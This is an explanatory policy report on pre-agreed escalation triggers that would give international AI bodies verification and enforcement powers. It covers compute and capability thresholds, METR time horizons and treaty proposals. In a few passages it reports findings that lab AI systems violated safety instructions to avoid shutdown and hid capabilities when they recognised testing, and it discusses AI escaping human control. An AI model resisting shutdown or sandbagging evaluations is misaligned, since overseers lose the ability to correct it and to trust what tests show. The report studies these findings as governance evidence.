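# Pre-agreed triggers for strengthening international AI institutions

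## What international AI bodies can do now and what a trigger would change

Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). These bodies collect research, write reports, compare ways of testing AI models and hold conferences. None of them can enter a developer's offices, demand its records or penalise a state. In 2024 a group of UN advisers thought that stronger powers might one day become necessary, but they did not specify when. States could agree in advance on a trigger that defines when such powers are needed and what states must then do.

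**Assessment** means gathering and judging evidence without power to inspect or compel anyone. In a town with no food inspectors, a doctor does this by counting food-poisoning cases and publishing the tally every year. For AI, **verification** means checking, by inspection, measurement or required disclosure, whether states or developers keep a commitment. The town's equivalent is hiring an inspector who may enter a kitchen and check the fridge temperature. **Enforcement** means imposing consequences, such as restrictions or sanctions, on those who break a commitment, as the town does when it fines the owner or shuts the kitchen.

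Now suppose the town council votes in January that if the clinic records twenty cases in any month, inspectors may enter every kitchen from the following Monday. This is an **escalation trigger**, a condition agreed in advance that, when met, starts a specified move to a stronger level of action. The council agrees to it before anyone knows whose kitchen will cause the outbreak, and doesn't have to hold its first argument about inspectors while people are in hospital. The AI case is harder in one respect, because a council already has authority over its restaurants, whereas states would have to consent both to the trigger and to the measures it activates.

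### The present bodies

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up two of the bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly conference. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need, and to work from existing research. So the Panel has no mandate to test models itself, and it cannot tell governments what to do. UN News (2026) described its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The Panel must also stay out of military matters.

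The Panel works fast. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC is slower partly because governments review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while the AI panel's members had full discretion over what went into their report. If a trigger relied on the Panel's findings, a government could not weaken an awkward finding before publication, but it could more easily disown the finding because it had never endorsed it. The thematic briefs, which are the Panel's quickest product, also go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so the newest evidence will often be less thoroughly checked.

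The conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year, on the margins of other UN events, to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to bind anyone. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Geneva co-chairs saw agreement emerging, which do not include inspection or penalties: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation because nobody can govern AI alone.

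The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a passage that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) highlights. The co-chairs of the New York meeting have the harder job of holding consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

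The International AI Safety Report, produced outside the UN, is also an assessment. It surveys the science on general-purpose AI and its risks. Governments announced what became the report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the UK government, and a second followed in 2026. The report overlaps in subject with the UN panel's work, and Yoshua Bengio, the 2026 edition's first-named author, is also one of the Panel's two co-chairs.

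The network of national AI safety and security institutes comes closest to verification, since its members specialise in evaluating models. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the stated purpose of "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". The UK government, which now coordinates the network, has since announced its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. National testing also falls short of inspection. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see only the test data that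 developers choose to share, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models. The Panel fits the model of building scientific consensus, and the Dialogue fits the model of building political consensus. None of the bodies above fits the separate model of enforcing standards or restrictions. The review lists open questions, including what rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate as AI develops. An escalation trigger would be one such rule.

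### The condition that UN advisers set in 2024

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was a group of experts whose task included considering a new international agency for AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), discusses an agency with real powers at the end but does not recommend creating one. In its consultations, the group found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with verification and enforcement powers, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It instead proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created versions of both a year later.

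However, they wrote that "if the risks of AI become more serious, and more concentrated", states might need to consider a stronger institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers.

This wording commits nobody to anything. That is not a fault in the advisers' report, but a treaty drafter would have to add commitments.

The advisers suggested that thresholds could include the prospect of someone developing AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They did not specify what an observer would measure as evidence that one of these thresholds had been reached.

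The thresholds leave unclear how much change would meet them. "More serious" has no baseline, and "more concentrated" could refer to a few companies, a few countries or a few kinds of harm. The wording of the threshold about uncontrollable systems doesn't settle whether the UN panel's findings of July 2026 would meet it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. One delegate could reasonably say that this is the "prospect" the advisers had in mind, and another could answer that laboratory behaviour is weak evidence about systems in use.

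The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI left any decision to begin a formal process to the member states. That is realistic, but the body did not say whether all of them must agree or a majority is enough, or whether an expert finding would oblige them to meet. It did suggest that experts keep watch and that the scientific panel commission research on the question.

The advisers' list of possible functions for an agency ranges from writing safety standards to investigating incident reports to verifying that states comply with their obligations. These functions differ enormously in cost and in how far they intrude on a state or company, and the advisers did not tie any of them to a particular threshold. Read literally, the condition leads states only to consider an institution, so a government could accept that the risks had become more serious, consider one and still do nothing.

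Of the two obstacles that the advisers found in 2024, the lack of a strong case for new powers has shrunk, as the panel's findings show. It is harder to tell whether governments have more appetite for those powers. In November 2026 governments wrote in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The United States and China had begun their own talks in September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Governments can acknowledge shared responsibility without consenting to inspection, and they may not even agree on which institution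 should receive new powers. They may accept a trigger more easily than an agency, since a trigger requires little of them until it is met. But a government that dislikes inspection may also refuse to promise it in advance.

### The problem of late evidence

Waiting until the danger is plain to negotiate stronger powers is risky. The advisers wrote that AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, and that a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They recommended continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue so that the world would not be surprised. Both now exist and may well prevent surprise, but their warnings will help only if somebody can act on them in time.

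The UN panel made the same difficulty a central theme of its first report, the *Preliminary Report*. The Panel calls it an "evidence challenge" on the report's web page, because policymakers need science to govern AI well, but the science may become clear only after the chance to act on it has passed. The report itself uses the term "evidence dilemma", because acting early also has the drawback that governments must rely on thin science.

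The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave several reasons why the evidence lags. Companies know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and they largely design the safety tests they apply to their own products. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests. They also get near-perfect scores on a growing number of these tests, which then can't be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, are even harder to evaluate because the behaviour that matters occurs over long tasks in real settings.

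Leading AI developers already have triggers of a kind. They have begun to restrict the release of models that cross risk thresholds in their internal policies. The Panel objects that the developers define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside checks.

The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse, because states take a long time to set up institutions. According to one study that the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. States agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025, appointed its members in February 2026 and had its first report in July 2026. This took 21 months, enough for three to five doublings, even though the panel has no power over anyone. An inspectorate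 would need a budget, legal rights of access and trained staff, and states would probably fight much harder over each of them.

Agreeing on a trigger early can let states finish the slowest part of the response, the bargaining over powers, money and law, before the trigger is met, although it doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner. But states must then choose the condition while the science is unsettled. For instance, the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. A trigger based on a poor measure could be met without good reason, or not be met in a real emergency. That is a good argument for requiring less proof for mild steps than for harsh ones, so that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection rather than unnecessary sanctions.

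Another reason to set the bar for inspection fairly low is that the evidence is unclear partly because outsiders cannot get access to it. *International AI Institutions* reports a similar worry from researchers who contrasted the rich data available to climate scientists with the restrictions on access that those who study digital technologies often face. If states required conclusive proof of danger before they allowed verification, they would often be asking for evidence that only verification could produce. The first trigger therefore has to rest on things that outsiders can observe or that developers must already disclose.

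## Deciding what the trigger switches on

A drafter has to decide what a trigger will start before choosing what evidence should meet it, because mild steps need less proof than harsh ones. The choice of step also determines how much states must prepare in advance.

### A ladder of consequences

The possible consequences form a ladder. The lowest rungs cost a state very little, and most states would fight hard against the highest.

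| Rung | What happens | What states need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A developer or state must report a specified event or activity | A definition of what to report, a legal duty to report it, a secure channel, staff to read the reports |
| Consultation | The states concerned must meet and answer questions by a deadline | Named contacts, a venue, technical advisers |
| Document access | Outside experts read test results, logs and training records | A legal right to the records, confidentiality rules, analysts with security clearance |
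| Inspection | Inspectors enter a data centre or test a model themselves | A right of entry, a register of sites, trained inspectors, tools for checking what chips have done, a standing budget |
| Restrictions | A developer must pause training or withdraw a model | A body with power to give the order, national laws that make developers obey, a way to check that they have |
| Sanctions | States penalise a state or company that broke its commitment | A finding of breach that other governments believe, an agreed list of penalties, states willing to bear the cost |

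The steps up to inspection verify compliance, while restrictions and sanctions enforce it. A treaty can set a separate trigger for each step, and a grave event could take states straight to inspection.

Even notification takes preparation. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 but still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in comments on a US framework for the most advanced AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) neither define an incident nor oblige either government to report one.

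Document access goes further than the self-reporting rules and initiatives that the European Union, the United States and China already have. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Document access also requires funding for experts to read the records. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, says major private laboratories spend more than that in a week.

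Inspection needs the most preparation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sets out what this could involve in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would give states 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the register at least every 90 days. They might also have to keep the chips where inspectors could reach them from an international airport within 12 hours.

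The strongest measures depend on the weaker ones. An order to pause training has little value if nobody can check that the chips have stopped, and governments will hesitate to impose sanctions over a breach they cannot confirm.

### How ready inspection is

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project in which they pool resources. They could not yet verify rules about the computations that run in data centres, which any limit on training would require, but Harack and colleagues expect that five years of work would make this possible. They rate a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies as a "no" today and a "maybe" after five years.

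Satellites can show a data centre but not what its chips are calculating, so the inspected state has to cooperate. It will want to prove what its chips did without giving away secrets. One scheme in the study would put verification hardware into data centres. States would also build a separate data centre that all sides had checked, where they could run tests on confidential information without exposing it.

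Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. A treaty that left out military systems might be easier to check. But *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published sixteen months later on 24 November 2026, still does not describe a finished set of tools. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih, Song and colleagues write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

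Scher and colleagues are more confident, believing that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. This difference in confidence probably has more to do with politics than engineering. MIRI's draft assumes governments alarmed enough to let foreign inspectors stay beside their chips, whereas the Oxford study looks for checks that states could accept while guarding their secrets.

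If states agree to open data centres to inspection after a serious incident, and the incident happens next spring, inspectors with a right of entry could count the chips, read documents and interview staff. They would struggle to establish what the chips had computed the month before, so they often could not tell the other states whether the developer had kept to the rules. They would also be slow. MIRI proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). By its figures, 100,000 H100 chips can perform that many in under three hours. A team that needed a month to recruit staff and find equipment would arrive long after such a run had finished.

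The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in the US framework. The framework requires the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI cannot block a release, and a developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement binds only to the extent of CAISI's capacity. An international trigger with the same flaw would also give a reluctant government a reason to underfund the inspectorate.

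States should start recruiting inspectors, registering data centres, developing tools and passing the national laws on entry when they sign the agreement, so that the trigger only has to switch on powers that already exist. This makes a trigger more expensive, since governments must pay for inspectors even if the trigger is never met. A cheaper option would be to release the money for this preparation only after a separate, easily met trigger.

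### Three proposals

Three recent proposals link conditions to consequences in different ways, but none contains a complete trigger for moving today's international bodies from assessment to verification.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer would have to undergo three kinds of audit once its model passed a threshold of training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits, which check the company's defences against theft and its risk management. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk, participating states would have to ensure that its development paused.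 The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

The paper gives no figure for the threshold and leaves it to the institutes. The proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread, so the institutes would have a large disagreement to settle. The power to pause also depends on tests that the paper describes as immature, so a developer could reasonably ask how an institute knows that a risk is unacceptable.

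The "conditional" part of the treaty concerns individual models. The auditors have their powers from the day the treaty takes effect, and the treaty doesn't specify what would lead states to adopt it. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the public and policymakers may have to see risk differently before states adopt it, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want countries to set up incident reporting now. They also want countries to start security and governance audits, and to make cloud companies report on their customers' computing, without waiting for a treaty. These steps would supply much of what the lower rungs need.

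MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would restrict training at once. It aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the world can do so safely. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. Before starting any run above 10^22 FLOP, developers must report it and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. A technical body can order a pause if worrying capabilities or behaviour appear. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the limit is well below the frontier.

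The United States and China would initially control the agreement through a council where each has a veto. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend, as a last resort, to narrowly targeted airstrikes, and the draft includes all of these measures from the start.

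Since governments are not ready for this, Appendix C describes a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential information on high-consequence systems every year and give each other notice of major training runs.
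3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
6. It puts the solutions into practice.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They set no test for moving from one stage to the next, and write only that states can take bigger steps as political will grows. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the appendix does not specify when advance notice of training runs should follow. An escalation trigger could fill that gap. For instance, the two governments could agree to start giving this notice within ninety days if a serious incident is reported through the channel. MIRI lists research on "trigger points" for safety measures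 among the things to do now, so the omission may reflect unfinished work.

### Chatham House's plan for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too politically damaging. They studied three past crises to learn what makes the response to a crisis last.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Governments could work through existing central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum and agreed on tougher rules for banks. One reform is a working quantified trigger. Regulators score the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and a bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

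In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, attackers used malicious software to lock computers and demand a ransom, infecting more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 was far larger and still produced few lasting international mechanisms. Governments disputed its origins, expertise became politicised, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power.

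The three cases, chosen for their differences, suggest that a crisis is more likely to strengthen existing institutions than to create good new ones, though three cases can't establish a general law. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want states to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm times. States would settle the scope, main duties and language, divide the text into modules they could adapt to a particular crisis, and rely on established means of enforcement where possible. Their precedent is a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016.

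The paper also recommends embedding "red lines" in these agreements. Crossing one would activate only "certain protocols", such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design biological weapons, rather than bring a whole treaty into force. Governments would still need the political will at the time to use the larger drafts. Wilkinson and colleagues propose automatic activation mainly for national emergency powers, such as those to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict their operations, with courts able to prevent misuse. A treaty could build on this by requiring every party to put such powers into national law, ready for an international trigger to activate.

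### The campaign for red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree to treat as unacceptable. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines, as Wilkinson and colleagues record. They named areas including child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Red lines were not among the areas of emerging agreement at the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July 2026.

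In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two main AI powers, agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A red line like this carries no consequence by itself. To turn it into an escalation trigger, states would have to specify how they will detect a violation and what they must do in response.

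### Would a trigger come too late?

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting and pausing later. They say nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, so developers could reach that point before anyone notices. Once someone has trained a system capable of catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures. Delay also allows chips to spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

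This argument is strong against a trigger that does nothing until people are hurt, but weaker against a series of measures that starts early. Notification can begin when the agreement is signed, and inspection can begin on fairly modest evidence. An immediate ban would also have to wait in practice. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so something must first change governments' minds.

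Part of the objection still holds, however. If a single system could escape human control for good, a trigger that required visible harm would be useless against that risk. Restrictions would have to begin at an earlier sign, such as a test result or the amount of compute used in training, and would sometimes stop harmless work.

### Would the major powers accept one before a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry internationally when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept outside access to training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue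 combined with heavy pressure through export controls could change its position.

Events since March have weakened this objection for the lowest rungs. The two governments now have a dialogue on AI and an agreed plan for an incident channel, though neither is a binding trigger. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Governments can prepare these measures before agreeing on when to use them.

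The problem of secrecy may have a technical solution. Lawfare describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. The Chinese writer Dong similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on Tsinghua University's website, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. If such checks worked across whole data centres, China could accept verification without granting the access it refuses today. But the Oxford study suggests that this would take years, and a government that simply wants to remain unchecked would find other reasons to refuse.

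Waiting for a crisis is risky. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises lead to lasting rules most often when they harm all the major powers alike and the cause is clear. An AI disaster might instead hit one country, have a disputed cause and be seen by a rival as an opportunity. A realistic first agreement would commit the United States and China to notification and consultation, and to funding the tools and staff for inspection. At the same time, they could negotiate the text on inspection and restrictions and leave it ready for adoption.

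## Using compute and capability as evidence

An early trigger needs an indicator that changes before anyone is hurt. Compute is an input to training, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model to test. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on compute, although they would rather limit training by what the finished model can do.

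### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. It learns from text that developers cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the standard estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

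Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, so the extra two trillion tokens would change the model's legal position but probably have very little effect on its abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of thresholds, since most risks vary continuously.

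The formula is only an estimate. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A drafter also has to decide whether to include abandoned runs, the compute spent on generating training data, and later training where the model practises on problems. Otherwise two honest developers could report very different totals for similar work.

### What the European threshold does

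Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing the threshold therefore brings closer scrutiny and shifts the burden of argument to the developer, but it doesn't stop anyone from training or selling a model.

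The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 white paper proposing a "pause button" for AI, cites this procedure as a model because it lets regulators act without new legislation.

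The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A treaty could avoid this delay by giving its threshold an expiry date, so that the parties must renew or replace it.

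### Why a fixed number ages

A compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. One is that developers keep using more compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be a sixteenth of the largest model's compute in two years, and inspectors will have many unremarkable models to review.

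A dangerous model may also come to need less compute, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. If they halved the requirement every year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in three years, well under the European threshold. The halving time is only illustrative, but there is little doubt that the requirement is falling. Scher and colleagues say the amounts of computing hardware that appear safe are safe only with the algorithms of mid-2025.

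Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. This can improve the system's results without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on compute used after training. It recommends keeping training compute as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

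Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around the compute count more directly. A student model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the European threshold. It won't match its teacher at everything, but it may learn the ability that worried the drafters. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but someone would first have to prove which model was the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that existing rules rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

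Compute is therefore a good indicator for notification but a poor one for restrictions. Even among treaty proposals that set a hard limit, the limit ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

### Capability thresholds

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators might ask the model to troubleshoot the steps of making a pathogen, break into a practice computer network or carry out a piece of AI research. They compare the result with a level agreed beforehand, such as the performance of a trained specialist.

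Leading developers set such levels in internal policies they call safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. A model reaches the High level, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses a similar system of "critical capability levels".

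The companies have repeatedly revised these frameworks, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation that September. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. States could borrow the companies' definitions, which reflect years of work, but a treaty has to prevent any party from loosening them alone.

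Even a numerical capability threshold can be hard to apply. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the company's progress in October 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Governments could cite different parts of that range to justify either acting or not acting.

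### Time horizons

METR also produces the best-known general measure of what AI agents can do, the **time horizon**. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour.

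To measure it, METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its own method. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

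where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model would complete a 24-hour task about 40% of the time, and would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. These figures are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in early 2026. A treaty that set its trigger at "eight hours" would therefore have to state the reliability it meant, because this model would pass at 50% and fail badly at 80%.

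The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not equal a day's work by an experienced employee.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did less well where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).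 But the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Measurement is getting harder as the models improve. METR had warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. This is understandable, since paying several specialists to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, but the figure a treaty would rely on therefore depends increasingly on guesses about how long a person would need.

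Small choices in the analysis can greatly change the measured time horizon near the top of the scale. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. When METR instead altered the data to give the model a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper. Under a trigger set at 10 hours, a developer could therefore avoid inspection because its model had become more reliable at easy tasks.

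METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A treaty should therefore specify the tasks and the method of analysis along with the threshold, and state whether the central estimate or the edge of the uncertainty range has to pass it.

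### The lead-time rule

If states agree on what level of an indicator would be dangerous and know how long they need to respond, they can calculate how far below that level to set the trigger.

Let L be the number of months between the moment the indicator passes the trigger and the moment the response works. Let D be the number of months in which the indicator doubles. During the response it doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). For the response to be ready when the indicator reaches the danger level, the trigger must satisfy

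trigger × 2^(L/D) = danger level

and so

trigger = danger level / 2^(L/D)

If a response takes 24 months and the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, the indicator doubles 6.7 times during the response, so the divisor is about 100. The UN took 21 months to go from agreeing on a scientific panel to reading its first report, so 24 months is not pessimistic.

If states consider a time horizon of 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) dangerous and need two years to respond, the trigger would have to be set at about 10 hours. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level by March 2026. Horizons are now at 27 hours, so a two-year response that started today would be ready when they had reached about 2,700 hours. If the danger level is below that, states that need two years to respond are already late.

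The divisor changes enormously with the two inputs:

| Response time (L) | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 64 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 4,096 | 102 | 11 |

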